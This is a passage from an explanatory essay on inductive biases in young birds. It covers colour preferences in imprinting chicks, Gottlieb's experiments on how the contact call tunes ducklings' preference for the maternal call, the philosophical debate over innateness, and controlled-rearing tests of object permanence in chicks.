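| yellow | 48 | almost flat; they preferred yellow to two of the eight alternatives |
| orange | 59 | flat; no significant preferences |
| blue | 48 | clear gradient |
| green | 48 | no clear preference |
| turquoise | 50 | a slope towards blue; they preferred turquoise to two greens, but one of the blues to turquoise |

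All six groups had the same amount of exposure to their disc and stayed equally close to it during training. When the familiar disc appeared opposite a blank screen on the test day, every group spent between 68 and 73 per cent of its time near the disc. The yellow group therefore approached yellow readily when there was nothing else to approach, even though it had little preference for yellow over other colours. An unbiased chick should not have shown this difference between red and yellow.

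It is less clear why the red group preferred a red it had not seen before. Wang and colleagues think the training red was not the shade chicks like best. The chicks may instead have liked slight novelty, as the pedal-pressing chicks did. In Bateson's model of this preference, as McCabe describes it, a chick gets better at noticing small differences as training goes on, so the more similar a new object is, the later the chick should be drawn to it. A preference for a very similar red after a whole day would fit that model. But the yellow group should then have preferred a slightly different yellow, and it showed no significant preference for one. A bias towards particular colours therefore seems the better explanation.

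The turquoise group's slope towards blue is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The printed p-values match tests that don't correct for the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues mention the Holm correction in their methods. If we apply it to the eight comparisons in each group, the red group's preference for the other red is still significant, but none of the turquoise group's three preferences are.

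### What untrained chicks preferred

If a bias towards certain colours caused these differences, chicks should show it without any training. Wang and colleagues gave 223 other dark-hatched chicks a choice between two discs during their first two hours of sight:

| Choice | Share of time with the first colour |
|---|---|
| red or yellow | 65% |
| red or orange | 49% (no significant preference) |
| blue or green | 55% |
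| blue or turquoise | 56% |

Untrained chicks preferred red and blue to yellow and green, and red and blue were also the colours that produced clear gradients. This is good evidence for a link, because the two results came from different birds. The percentages are a less certain guide to the strength of the bias, because chicks imprint quickly. A chick that went to red first could have started to learn red within two hours, which would exaggerate its original preference.

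Chicks prefer red discs as companions, but they do not prefer red for every purpose. *In paired preference tests, domestic chicks innately choose the colour green* (Protti-Sánchez, Mayer and Rowland, 2023), a study of foraging biases, found that chicks chose green over red. Freeland and colleagues note that earlier studies of colour preference disagree, probably because they used different tasks, different backgrounds and chicks of different ages.

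### The model, worked through

Wang and colleagues' model gives each colour a value, written pref, for how attractive the chick finds it. When a chick has to choose between colours i and j, the model predicts:

choice of i over j = pref_i / (pref_i + pref_j)

At each step of exposure, the values change by this rule:

new pref_i = pref_i × (1 + 0.01 × w_i)

The weight w_i is largest for the colour on the screen and falls in a narrow bell curve on either side, so similar colours gain nearly as much as the one the chick sees and distant colours gain almost nothing. The starting values come from the untrained chicks, which found red and orange equally attractive and yellow about half as attractive.

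In a simplified version with only two colours, red starts at 1 and yellow at 0.5, and w is 1 for the colour the chick sees and 0 for the other. After 100 steps, the value of the colour on the screen has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. A red-imprinted chick then has values of 2.7 for red and 0.5 for yellow, so it chooses red 2.7/3.2 = 84 per cent of the time. A yellow-imprinted chick has 1.35 for yellow and 1 for red, so it chooses yellow 1.35/2.35 = 57 per cent of the time.

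| | Before training | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-imprinted chick chooses red | 67% | 84% | 98% |
| Yellow-imprinted chick chooses yellow | 33% | 57% | 91% |

The yellow-imprinted chick needs about 70 steps to find yellow as attractive as red. If tested then, it would seem to have learned nothing, although its preference for yellow would have risen from 33 to 50 per cent. This may be why the real yellow group had such a flat gradient after a day.

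The published model covers the whole range of colours, so it can also describe how learning spreads to similar ones. In the model, attachment starts out broad and narrows with experience. Suppose a colour lies one standard deviation along the bell curve from the training colour, so that w is 0.61, and both started out equally attractive. The chick would choose the training colour over the other only 60 per cent of the time after 100 steps, and 76 per cent after 300.

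To test this, Wang and colleagues imprinted 28 more chicks on red and 35 on yellow for five days instead of one. As the model predicted, the yellow group caught up. Both groups now accepted the most similar colour and clearly preferred their own disc to the rest. R², the share of the variation along a curve that a model accounts for, was as follows:

| Imprinted on | Exposure | Steps in the model | R² |
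|---|---|---|---|
| red | one day | 100 | 0.979 |
| red | five days | 300 | 0.807 |
| yellow | five days | 300 | 0.738 |
| yellow | one day | 100 | 0.392 |

The low value for one day of yellow makes the fit look worse than it is, because a nearly flat curve has little variation to explain. Two choices by Wang and colleagues helped the model fit the other conditions. They scaled its predictions to the strongest preference the chicks showed, and they counted five days of exposure as three times as many steps as one day. The starting curve also rests on only two comparisons, red with yellow and red with orange, although the range contains nine colours.

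The groups that the published fits leave out are harder to explain. The model starts with equal preferences for orange and red, so in the simplified version an orange-imprinted chick should choose orange over yellow 84 per cent of the time after a day. The actual orange-imprinted chicks had no significant preference for orange over any other colour. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because untrained chicks like red and orange equally, but that does not explain why the group did not prefer orange to yellow.

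The simplified version also fits the results for green poorly. Untrained chicks preferred blue to green by only 55 to 45, a much smaller bias than the one for red over yellow. From that starting point, the simplified version predicts that after 100 steps blue-imprinted chicks will choose blue over green 77 per cent of the time, and green-imprinted chicks will choose green 69 per cent of the time. The real green group showed no clear preference. The full model might do better on both colours, but on these figures a difference in starting preferences seems to be only part of the explanation.

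### Why red and not brown

Chicks do not seem to have evolved a preference for the main colour of hens, which is brown. Freeland and colleagues measured the feathers of museum specimens of jungle fowl hens and found that they were yellowish brown, with only the head reddish. Wang and colleagues argue that the preference depends on how well a colour distinguishes a hen from everything else, so a good cue is one that is common on hens and rare elsewhere.

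Bayes' rule, written out for an object of a given colour, makes this exact:

P(hen | colour) = P(colour | hen) × P(hen) / [P(colour | hen) × P(hen) + P(colour | not hen) × P(not hen)]

Suppose one in ten things a chick glimpses is a hen, and colours occur with the frequencies below. All these numbers are invented.

| Colour | Share of glimpses of hens | Share of glimpses of other things | Probability that it is a hen |
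|---|---|---|---|
| red | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| brown | 60% | 40% | 14% |
| blue | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| green | 0.5% | 40% | 0.1% |

Here a glimpse of a hen is six times as likely to show brown as red, but red is much better evidence of a hen, because so little else is red. A chick that approached red things would find its mother more reliably than one that approached brown things.

Wang and colleagues tested whether red is rare by taking about 3,000 measurements of flowers, leaves, soil and minerals from public databases and calculating how the four types of colour-sensing cone in a typical bird's eye would respond to them. Dull greens, browns and greys dominated, and reds were uncommon. This supports the argument, although we can't tell how often a chick on the forest floor sees a flower from a database that lists each flower once.

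The argument works less well for blue. Wang and colleagues suggest that chicks prefer blue to green because blue is rarer in nature. But a colour that never appears on a hen is no evidence that something is a hen, however rare the colour is. Their account of hens mentions brown, yellow and red, but not blue. Blue beats green in the invented table only because the table includes a little blue on hens, and even then brown is a far better cue than blue. The theory therefore predicts that untrained chicks should prefer red to brown and brown to blue. Wang and colleagues predict the preference for red over brown, but they did not test brown discs.

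### How Bayesian is it?

Wang and colleagues call their model of learning Bayesian, and it does have the right form. Dividing one colour's value by another's gives the odds that the chick will choose the first over the second. Each step of exposure multiplies those odds by up to 1.01, just as Bayesian updating multiplies prior odds by a likelihood ratio. In this model, the starting bias can seem to fade without going away. In the two-colour example, the red-imprinted chick's odds of choosing its own colour are four times the yellow-imprinted chick's, both before training and after 300 steps. But the gap between their probabilities of doing so shrinks from 34 percentage points to 7, because neither probability can exceed 100%.

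But the values are preferences rather than probabilities. They measure how much a chick wants to be near a colour, and the chick need not have any belief about its mother's colour. The factor of 1.01 is a learning speed that the modellers chose. It is not a likelihood in the usual sense, because they did not derive it from how probable the chick's experience would be under different hypotheses. The hen calculation does use real conditional probabilities, but it is a separate argument about evolution. The learning model's starting values came from the behaviour of chicks in the same laboratory, not from the colours of hens and leaves, so they describe the prior without explaining it.

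As with Bateson and Jaeckel's red and yellow lights, adding could produce much the same pattern as multiplying. Suppose each step adds 0.017 to the value of the colour on the screen. With the same starting values, the red-imprinted chick would choose red 84 per cent of the time after 100 steps and 92 per cent after 300. The yellow-imprinted chick would choose yellow 69 and then 85 per cent of the time. Red again leads early, and yellow mostly catches up. Wang and colleagues compared the chicks' behaviour with an unbiased model, which the results clearly contradict, but not with a biased model that adds. Their data are therefore strong evidence that chicks start with colour preferences that affect what they learn, but weaker evidence that learning multiplies those preferences.

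Other Bayesian work on chicks and colour has had mixed results. *Color generalization across hue and saturation in chicks* (Scholtyssek, Osorio and Baddeley) described chicks' behaviour with a simple Bayesian model. The earlier *Colour generalization by domestic chicks* (Baddeley, Osorio and Jones) tested a Bayesian extension of Shepard's theory on chicks trained with one or two colours. The theory correctly predicted that chicks would not extend their response beyond the training colours on the line from red to yellow. But some chicks preferred an intermediate colour to the ones they had trained with, and the researchers had to add uncertainty about the stimulus to explain this. After training on two complementary colours, chicks did not respond to the grey in between, although the theory predicted that they would. Osorio co-authored both papers and the 2024 study, so these are not independent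 endorsements of the approach.

The update rule also does not easily explain an experiment in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*. Sixteen chicks spent a day with a green hourglass shape and another sixteen with a blue cube. All then lived for five days with both the familiar object and an unfamiliar one. At first the green group spent 65 per cent of its time near the hourglass, but two days later this had fallen to 52 per cent, which is no preference. The blue group stayed at about 62 per cent throughout. When other chicks had three days with their object instead of one, both groups kept their preference.

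The researchers concluded that predispositions pull a chick back towards the colours it naturally favours until its memory has consolidated. This agrees with Wang and colleagues about the importance of starting preferences, but their update rule contains no such pull. If a chick sees two objects equally often, both values grow by the same factor and the odds stay where they were. The slide back is easier to explain if the predisposition is a separate influence that persists alongside the memory, as Bolhuis proposed for chicks' preference for hens. (The groups were small, and the objects differed in shape as well as colour.)

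### An associative account

Bateson and Horn built a neural network that imprints without anything resembling a hypothesis or a probability. As McCabe describes it, one layer of units responds to features such as colour, shape and size, a second learns to recognise particular combinations of these features, and a third controls approach and withdrawal. A connection strengthens when the units at both ends are active together and weakens when only the receiving unit is active. Some connections run directly from the feature units to the approach units, so the network can have preferences before it has learned anything.

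With suitable settings, the network learns to prefer its training object even when some objects were more attractive at the start, and it generalises to similar objects. It also develops a sensitive period that imprinting itself brings to an end. Wang and colleagues' equations do not produce such a period. But the network has many more parts and settings to adjust, so it is less surprising that it can match a wide range of results.

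An associative network and a Bayesian theory can also describe the same learner at different levels. Shepard and Kannappan showed this with a network of 20 input units, one for each point along a scale such as pitch. Higher units responded to progressively wider stretches of the scale, each representing a possible extent of a kind. When a response was rewarded, the network strengthened the connections to it from every active unit. Neighbouring points activated some of the same higher units, so the response spread to them, falling off exponentially with distance as Shepard had derived from probabilities. If something similar happens in chicks, a chick could behave as if it were averaging over hypotheses when it is only strengthening connections.

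Bateson and Horn's network and Wang and colleagues' equations make different predictions about what happens to an old attachment when a chick meets something new. In an experiment that McCabe describes, chicks trained for two hours with one object, and some then trained for three more hours with a second. The extra training weakened their preference for the first object even when the alternative was a third object they had never seen. The network can explain this, because connections that encode the first object weaken while the chick is watching the second. In Wang and colleagues' equations, training with the second object raises its value and those of similar colours, so the odds between the first and the third should not change unless the third resembles the second. A modeller could add forgetting to the equations, so that values drift back towards their starting points, and this might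 also account for the chicks that lost their preference for the green hourglass.

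## Changing what the embryo hears

In most of the experiments so far, researchers controlled what a bird saw. It is harder to control what a bird hears, because its hearing develops before its sight and it can already hear inside the egg. Newly hatched bobwhite quail identify their own species mainly by ear, according to *Auditory and visual determinants of maternal preference in bobwhite quail neonates*.

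Ducklings appear to have an innate preference for the maternal call of their own species. Mallard and wood ducklings that hatch in an incubator and never hear a hen still go to their own species' call when they have to choose between a mallard's and a wood duck's. Gottlieb (1991), in *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, explains that each species responds to a different feature. Mallard ducklings need a call that repeats at about four notes a second, give or take half a note, while wood ducklings need notes that fall in pitch at around 1,200 hertz. These preferences are specific to the ducklings' own species, unlike chicks' preferences for heads and jointed movement. Gilbert Gottlieb, the American psychologist who had tested ducklings with stuffed hens, spent much of his career trying to find out where these preferences come from.

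### Muted embryos

A mallard embryo begins to call late on the 24th day of incubation, about three days before it hatches. An experimenter who wants to stop it hearing any duckling must keep it away from other eggs and mute it, because it can hear its own calls. Gottlieb muted embryos by coating the membranes of the voice organ with surgical glue. In 1971 he reported that ducklings deprived of these sounds no longer favoured the mallard call over a chicken's.

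In 1975 he published three papers on what had gone wrong. In the first, he showed that muted, isolated ducklings were insensitive to the higher frequencies of the mallard call 24 hours after hatching. In the second, he prevented this deficit by playing muted embryos a recording of the contact call, a soft call that ducklings make when content. In the third, he reported that deprived ducklings caught up by 48 hours after hatching, although they had still not heard a duckling's voice.

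Gottlieb then tested the rhythm of the call. Ducklings preferred the maternal call at its normal rate, 3.7 notes a second, only if they had heard the embryonic contact call at four notes a second, close to the mother's rate. Recordings of the contact call at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second worked no better than silence. The ducklings' preference therefore depended on a specific experience, whereas music or a running wheel could bring out the dark-hatched chicks' preference for a stuffed fowl.

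Gottlieb found something similar in wood ducks. Their young make sounds with falling notes, and wood ducklings that had not heard such sounds were much less selective about the maternal call. To a human ear, a mallard embryo sounds nothing like a mallard hen, but he writes that in both species the ducklings' own voices contain the critical feature of the hen's call "in an abstract way".

The timing of the necessary experience is less clear. By 1991 Gottlieb held that the experience works only before hatching, and that a duckling's calls change after hatching and lose the necessary features. But in one of his earlier experiments, recordings had worked equally well before and after hatching, so the time limit may depend on details of the procedure.

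Wild hens call to their eggs, so the mother's voice might teach embryos even more. Reynolds (1977), in *Embryonic auditory experience and maternal call recognition*, tested this with domestic mallard embryos that could all hear themselves and their siblings. From the 21st day of incubation, some also heard a mallard hen every 21 seconds, and others a jungle fowl hen. About 15 hours before hatching, Reynolds cut a small hole in each shell, attached electrodes to the embryo's bill and counted its bill claps before and during a one-minute test call.

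| Extra call heard in the egg | Claps per minute, before and during the mallard call | Claps per minute, before and during the jungle fowl call |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30, then 55 | 24, then 13 |
| mallard | 27, then 48 | 22, then 26 |
| jungle fowl | 21, then 28 | 23, then 30 |

Embryos that had heard only ducklings responded to the mallard call, and several days of hearing a mallard hen did not strengthen the response. Embryos that had heard the jungle fowl did not clearly respond to either call. Reynolds found this puzzling, because embryos that had simply learned the call they heard should have responded to it. The figures are rough, because each comes from between eight and eleven embryos, which varied a great deal. Reynolds discarded 42 of the original 100 embryos because of accidents and unreadable recordings, and could easily have missed a modest benefit from hearing the mallard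 hen.

### Teaching a duckling the wrong call

If the contact call helps to create the preference for mallards, ducklings that have not heard it should learn more easily to prefer another species. In 1987 Gottlieb showed that muted mallard ducklings could learn to prefer a chicken's call or a wood duck's. But he had tested these two calls against each other, so he did not know whether the ducklings could learn to prefer either one to the mallard's, and he admits that he did not believe they could.

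In that test, which he published in 1991, muted ducklings that had not heard the contact call came to prefer the foreign call even with the mallard call playing at the same time. Hearing the contact call protected ducklings against this. *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences in Northern Bobwhite* (Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter, 2008) describes the difference as one of degree. After 11 to 30 hours of a chicken's call, ducklings with normal voices lost their usual preference for the mallard call, while muted ducklings came to prefer the chicken's.

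The protection also depends on how the ducklings live after hatching. Harshaw and colleagues describe two other experiments by Gottlieb, in which ducklings heard a chicken's call over several days. Those that lived with other ducklings, or had something to touch, came to prefer the chicken's call, but those that lived alone did not. Researchers often isolate animals to see which behaviour develops without social experience. Here, isolation made the ducklings' preference for their own species' call harder to change, so an experimenter who tested only isolated ducklings would have thought that preference more fixed than it is in ducklings that live together.

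Harshaw and colleagues changed a similar preference in bobwhite quail in five minutes. They placed day-old chicks one at a time in an arena and played the maternal call of another species, the Japanese quail, each time the chick called. Other chicks heard the same calls at the same times as a chick in the first group, regardless of their own behaviour. A day later, each chick could approach either the bobwhite or the Japanese quail call.

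| Training with the Japanese quail call | Preferred bobwhite | Preferred Japanese | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| five minutes, in answer to the chick | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| five minutes, unconnected with the chick | 18 | 8 | 5 |

A call played in response to a chick's own calls is better evidence of a parent than one that plays regardless, since parents answer their young and most other sources of noise do not. But more training did not move the chicks further, as it should have if they were simply accumulating evidence. After ten minutes of answered calls, 16 chicks preferred the bobwhite call and only four the Japanese quail call. Chicks did come to prefer the Japanese call when it was played after a varying number of their own calls. The experiment shows that a preference can be strong against one kind of experience and weak against another, so a single number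 cannot fully describe the strength of a prior.

### The prior depends on where one starts

An experimenter who meets a mallard duckling on the day it hatches finds a bird with a strong prior in favour of mallard calls. Part of that prior is the result of what it heard in the egg. In Bayesian terms, the posterior from one stage of life is the prior for the next:

odds after training = odds before the contact call × effect of the contact call × effect of training

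An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce Gottlieb's results. Suppose an embryo starts with odds of 3 to 2 in favour of the mallard call over a chicken's. Hearing the contact call multiplies these odds by 10, and hearing the chicken's call for a day divides them by 15.

| | At first | At hatching | After a day of the chicken's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duckling that heard the contact call | 3 to 2 (60%) | 15 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
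| Duckling that did not | 3 to 2 (60%) | 3 to 2 (60%) | 1 to 10 (9%) |

The percentages give the chance of choosing the mallard. Harshaw and colleagues report that the first duckling loses its preference and the second reverses it. Both hatched without ever hearing a hen and got the same training, so someone who knew nothing about their time in the egg would conclude that they had different innate priors.

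The phrase "the duckling's prior" is therefore incomplete unless we specify a time. A preference can exist before the bird has seen anything but after it has been listening for three days. The same applies to colour. Wang and colleagues tested chicks that had seen nothing, so they measured the prior at first sight, which may differ from any prior the embryo had a week earlier.

Learning in the egg still depends on an earlier inductive bias. Hearing four notes a second is not enough for a duckling to infer that its mother will call at that rate, or that it should walk towards a bird that does. The embryo must have been disposed to use the rhythm of its own contact call as a guide to hers before it could learn anything from that call. This bias is more general than a stored copy of the mallard call, since a similar mechanism could tune a wood duckling to falling notes.

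The embryo also makes some of the data it learns from. Retinal waves may give the developing visual system training data in a comparable way. A mallard embryo calls as it does largely because it is a mallard, so part of its experience comes from its inheritance. Saying that nature supplies the prior and nurture the data is therefore a simplification.

### What the recovery leaves to maturation

Between 24 and 48 hours after hatching, the deprived ducklings, which had never heard a duckling, became sensitive to the high frequencies they had been missing. Bayes' rule cannot explain this change, because a learner's odds should stay the same when it gets no data. The title of Gottlieb's third 1975 paper calls the change "maturational rectification", and it does seem to result from some process of growth that does not depend on hearing those sounds.

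According to Gottlieb, experience can maintain something that has already developed, affect when something develops, or bring about something that would not otherwise appear. Hearing the contact call affected only when ducklings became sensitive to high frequencies. The delay may still matter, because a wild hen leads her brood from the nest about a day after they hatch, when a deprived duckling would still hear her poorly.

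The preference for rhythm is harder to classify, because tests after hatching cannot show whether the contact call creates it or maintains it. The call maintains the preference if the embryo favours four notes a second before it first calls, and creates it if not. The recovery at 48 hours does not rule out a lasting effect of the contact call, since ducklings without it remained open to another species' call.

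"Maturation" is also partly a label for whatever influences remain after an experimenter removes one kind of experience. The deprived ducklings still moved, felt their shells and heard the incubator. Their recovery shows that they could come to hear the high frequencies without hearing ducklings' voices, but it doesn't show that they needed no experience at all.

### Lehrman and Lorenz

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman had made this kind of objection in 1953, in a critique of Lorenz. The ethologists Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen then drew a sharp line between innate and acquired behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they expected innate behaviour to be constant in form, typical of the species, and fully developed even in animals that had grown up alone and without practice. Their main test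 was the deprivation experiment. If a songbird that had never heard its species sing still sang the right song, they would call the song innate.

Lehrman replied that such an experiment shows only that the bird did not need whatever the experimenter took away. An animal that grows up alone still has its own body, movements and voice. Gottlieb's ducklings, for example, later hatched in an incubator without a hen, but they still had their own voices. It can also be hard to guess which experiences an animal needs. In work by Wallman that Gottlieb cites, chicks that could not see their toes for two days after hatching later stared at mealworms instead of eating them.

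Tinbergen largely accepted the criticism. By 1963 he thought it harmful to call behaviour innate, and held that deprivation experiments can show only what does not matter. Lorenz changed his definition but, according to *The instinct concept of the early Konrad Lorenz*, never gave up the dichotomy.

In 1965 Lorenz conceded that no behaviour is innate as a whole, and asked instead where an animal gets the information that fits it to its world. He saw only two possible sources: learning from the environment within a lifetime, and natural selection over many generations. He called what comes from selection innate. A labourer's calluses form where tools have rubbed the skin, but an ostrich hatches with calluses where its legs will later press on the ground.

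Lorenz applied this to sticklebacks, small fish whose males fight red-bellied rivals. He concluded that if a stickleback that has never seen a rival attacks a red-bellied dummy, it has innate information about rivals. If it does not attack, the result is ambiguous. *How not to identify innate behaviors* reports his warning that the experimenter may have withheld "building stones" the fish needed to develop, rather than information.

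By this distinction, the ducklings' contact call looks like information rather than a building stone like food or warmth, because its rate mattered and not just any sound was enough. But Lorenz could answer that selection is still the ultimate source of the information. Mallard embryos call at roughly the same rate as mallard hens, and if they did not, their own voices would be a poor guide to their mothers. Selection may have favoured embryos that call at a useful rate and learn from it.

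This would preserve Lorenz's question but not his assumption that all the inherited information must be in the genome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of reptiles whose sex depends on the temperature of the egg. Selection has shaped how the parents build their nests, so the warmth of a nest can carry information from past generations, just as a gene can. Ducklings may receive some of their inherited information through sound. Selection and learning would then be two stages in passing on the same information, rather than the exclusive alternatives Lorenz took them to be.

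Gottlieb's own alternative was probabilistic epigenesis. He contrasted two pictures of development:

predetermined: genes → structure → activity and experience

probabilistic: genes ↔ structure ↔ activity and experience

In the second picture, experience can change which genes are active, and causes lie in relationships between parts of the system. One of his examples is a strain of rat that develops high blood pressure. Pups of this strain develop it only when mothers of the same strain suckle them, and normal pups suckled by those mothers do not develop it. This is a good argument against treating genes as a finished plan, but causes still differ from one another. Incubator warmth and the contact call both help to produce a normal duckling, but only the call has the hen's rhythm.

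### Attempts at a definition

Philosophers have tried to keep the word "innate" usable by defining it more carefully. André Ariew, for example, bases his definition on canalisation, a term from the biologist C. H. Waddington, who pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder it is to knock the ball out. Ariew suggests that a trait is innate to the extent that its development resists changes in the environment.

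Canalisation allows for degrees, but a trait that resists one change may not resist another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the brown-headed cowbird, whose song depends less than the song sparrow's on hearing other males but more on how females respond. Neither song is simply more canalised than the other. The mallard preference likewise survives the absence of a hen but not the absence of ducklings' voices. Gottlieb adds that experience can itself make a trait more canalised, since hearing the contact call makes ducklings resist foreign calls.

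In a second proposal, Richard Samuels counts a mental trait as innate if it is psychologically primitive, meaning that psychology can use it in explanations but cannot explain how the animal got it. The obvious counterexamples come from brain damage. An injury can leave somebody convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and psychology cannot explain that belief as learned or inferred, but nobody would call it innate. Samuels therefore adds that the trait must arise in normal development. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, objects that it is unclear what counts as normal, or where psychological explanation stops.

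Carruthers prefers to define "innate" as "unlearned", and counts as learning any process that extracts information from input according to rules. This definition works surprisingly well for the ducklings if we apply it to each part of the preference separately. Tuning to four notes a second looks learned, because it depends on the rate the embryo hears. The late recovery of the high frequencies looks unlearned. So does the disposition to use one's own rhythm as a guide to a parent's, unless someone finds an earlier experience that produces it. The definition implies that a bird can hatch with learned preferences, which conflicts with the everyday use of "innate" to mean "present at birth".

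### Whether to drop the distinction

Some researchers think the word "innate" is too flawed to keep using. Matteo Mameli and Patrick Bateson found 26 candidate definitions of innateness and thought only eight were reasonably promising. These include being typical of the species, being an adaptation and being insensitive to certain changes in the environment. Someone who shows that a trait has one of these properties may wrongly assume it has the others. A mallard's preference for its mother's call is typical of the species and probably an adaptation, but whether it develops depends on what the embryo hears.

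Scientists may be as prone to this as anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes questionnaire studies in which people called a bird's song innate if it was fixed, typical or useful, even when it lacked the other two properties. Scientists answered much as other people did, although the samples of scientists were small. If scientists keep returning to the everyday idea, a new technical definition may not help, and the philosopher Paul Griffiths concludes that science should do without the concept of innateness.

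The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik made a broader case in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), where she said that nature versus nurture "just isn't the right framework". Her example is a genetic disorder that leaves babies unable to process a substance in food. They become mentally disabled if they eat it but are fine if they avoid it. The disability requires both the gene and the diet, so it makes no sense to ask how much each contributed. Gopnik would rather trace how genes and environment interact to produce each trait. She also thinks that neither nativism nor empiricism describes children well, because even newborns show abstract structure, which experience then changes.

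Her example shows that one child's disability can't be divided into percentages. It is a weaker objection to asking what a learner starts with, a question Gopnik herself relies on. In the same interview, she explains differences between children and scientists partly by their priors. Someone with a lot of experience should need more evidence to change their mind, while a learner with a flatter prior pays more attention to what is new. That comparison makes sense whether the priors came from genes, earlier learning or both.

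The philosophers Slobodan Perovic and Ljiljana Radenovic offer a similar way out of the dispute. They suggest that nativists mainly want to show that an animal's response to an experience depends on structure already in place, while empiricists mainly want to show that the environment helped to build that structure. Both can be right about the same duckling. But structure that was in place before one experience may have come from an earlier one, so its presence beforehand doesn't show that it is innate. Not all of it can be learned, however, because by Marcus's regress argument the first thing an embryo learns must depend on some mechanism it did not learn.

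In 1991 Bateson advised researchers to say what they mean, even if it takes more space. A researcher studying mallards might write, "Ducklings that hear contact calls at about four notes a second before hatching prefer a maternal call at about that rate afterwards." This is clumsier than calling the preference innate, but it specifies the bird's earlier experience and the age at which the preference appears. It also leaves open what the embryo prefers before it makes its first sound, which a further experiment could test.

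## Rearing birds where experience contradicts the prior

Gottlieb deprived his ducklings of one kind of experience and observed what developed without it. This kind of experiment can show that a bird has a bias, but not how strong the bias is. A chick might give up an expectation after an hour of evidence against it, or keep it for life. To find out which, an experimenter has to rear the chick in a world where the expectation is false, because in an ordinary world a flexible learner and a rigid one would both end up with the right answer.

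Wood and colleagues did this with object permanence, the expectation that an object out of sight still exists and follows a continuous path. The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that human infants lack this expectation until they are eight or nine months old, because younger ones do not search for hidden objects. Later researchers found signs of it in the first few months using easier tasks, but even babies that young have seen many things disappear and come back. Chicks can search within days of hatching, but earlier results with them were mixed. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of chicken cognition, chicks in one study chose the correct screen when a ball they had imprinted on went behind it. In other studies, they had trouble using the direction such a ball was moving before it disappeared to predict where it would end up.

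### Hiding an object for the first time

In their first experiment, Wood and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with a monitor at either end. For four days, the only object each chick saw was a red shape with three lobes that moved around a virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of it. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a pile of grain does not keep a fixed shape as an object does.

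From the fifth day, the chick could start a test by walking up to the red shape. Two virtual screens then rose from the floor, one on each side of the shape. In the easier test, the shape moved behind one of the screens. In the harder one, a screen slid to the middle, covered the shape and slid back with the shape still hidden behind it. For the next two minutes, a camera tracked which screen the chick stood near. A computer ran every trial, and each chick completed 1,351 on average.

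The chicks spent more time near the screen that hid the shape in both the easier test (p = 0.0003) and the harder one (p = 0.005). Their preference was strong in the first minute and weak in the second. In the first minute, all eight chicks passed the easier test and seven passed the harder one. The harder test is meant to show that a chick can track an object it cannot see, but the correct screen was also the only one that had moved, so a chick that was simply drawn to movement could have passed.

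### A world where objects swap places

In the second experiment, four new chicks lived for four days in a natural world. The red shape turned on the spot, two screens rose beside it, and it moved behind one of them. After up to 20 seconds, the screens sank into the floor, and the shape was still there. Four other chicks lived in an unnatural world, where the shape always appeared behind the other screen, though no continuous path could have taken it there. Each chick lived through thousands of these events, and the shape's location was perfectly predictable in both worlds.

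In the tests that followed, the screens stayed up, so the chicks got no further evidence about where the shape went. A chick that had learned the rule of the unnatural world should have waited at the other screen. None of the four did. Like the chicks from the natural world, they searched where a real object would have been:

| World | Chicks | p | Effect size (d) | Chicks that preferred the natural screen |
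|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 4 | 0.02 | 2.29 | 4 |
| unnatural | 4 | 0.03 | 2.00 | 4 |

The p-values and effect sizes cover the whole two minutes, and the last column covers the first.

Four birds is a very small group, although each chick in this experiment completed 1,661 trials on average. The large number of trials makes it nearly certain that these four birds preferred the natural screen, but it is much weaker evidence of what chicks in general would do. If half of all chicks could learn the swap, a sample of four would still include none of them one time in sixteen.

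The finding that the two groups behaved almost identically is less secure. With four birds in each group, a comparison can reliably detect only differences of at least about 2.4 times the usual spread between birds. In the first minute, the effect size was 5.59 in the natural world and 2.48 in the unnatural one. The contrary experience may therefore have weakened the preference, or made it more variable, without reversing it.

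### Two signs of an inductive bias

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is an inductive bias because the chicks showed both of the usual signs of one. Chicks in the first experiment made inferences that went beyond their data, and those in the second failed to learn something their data supported.

The evidence for the first sign is good. Chicks that had never seen anything hidden could not have learned from experience what hidden objects do. But they had watched the red shape move smoothly for four days. They could have hatched with a more general assumption, that whatever holds for objects in view also holds for objects out of view, and then learned from the red shape that objects move continuously. This would still be an inductive bias, but a less specific one, and a moderate empiricist could accept it more easily. (The shape did also switch monitors every two hours, so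 the chicks' experience included nearly fifty jumps.)

The second sign is harder to establish. Showing a limit on learning requires evidence that chicks cannot learn a rule, but the experiment shows only that four chicks did not learn it in four days. The rules of the two worlds were equally predictable, but they may not have been equally easy to learn. In the unnatural world, a chick that wanted to be near the shape had to walk away from where it had last seen it. A useful comparison would be a world with one wide screen, where the shape always enters at one end and stops, still hidden, at the other. The chick would again have to ignore where the shape disappeared, but nothing impossible would happen. If chicks failed to learn that too, the difficulty would be the kind of rule, not object permanence.

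The chicks also had little reason to learn the rule, because when the screens came down they could see the shape and walk to it from wherever they had been waiting.

### Experience that does make a difference

Some experience can affect chicks' expectations about objects. Wood and colleagues cite an earlier study from the same laboratory, *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence* (Prasad, Wood and Wood, 2019), in which chicks raised with an object that visibly jumped from place to place later did worse on tests of object permanence. Thousands of jumps behind a screen, by contrast, did not reverse chicks' expectations.

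Learning to recognise an object also requires the right kind of input. In other studies by this laboratory, chicks raised with fast-moving objects did not recognise them from new angles or at new speeds. Chicks raised with objects that changed in abrupt steps were worse at telling their own object from others.

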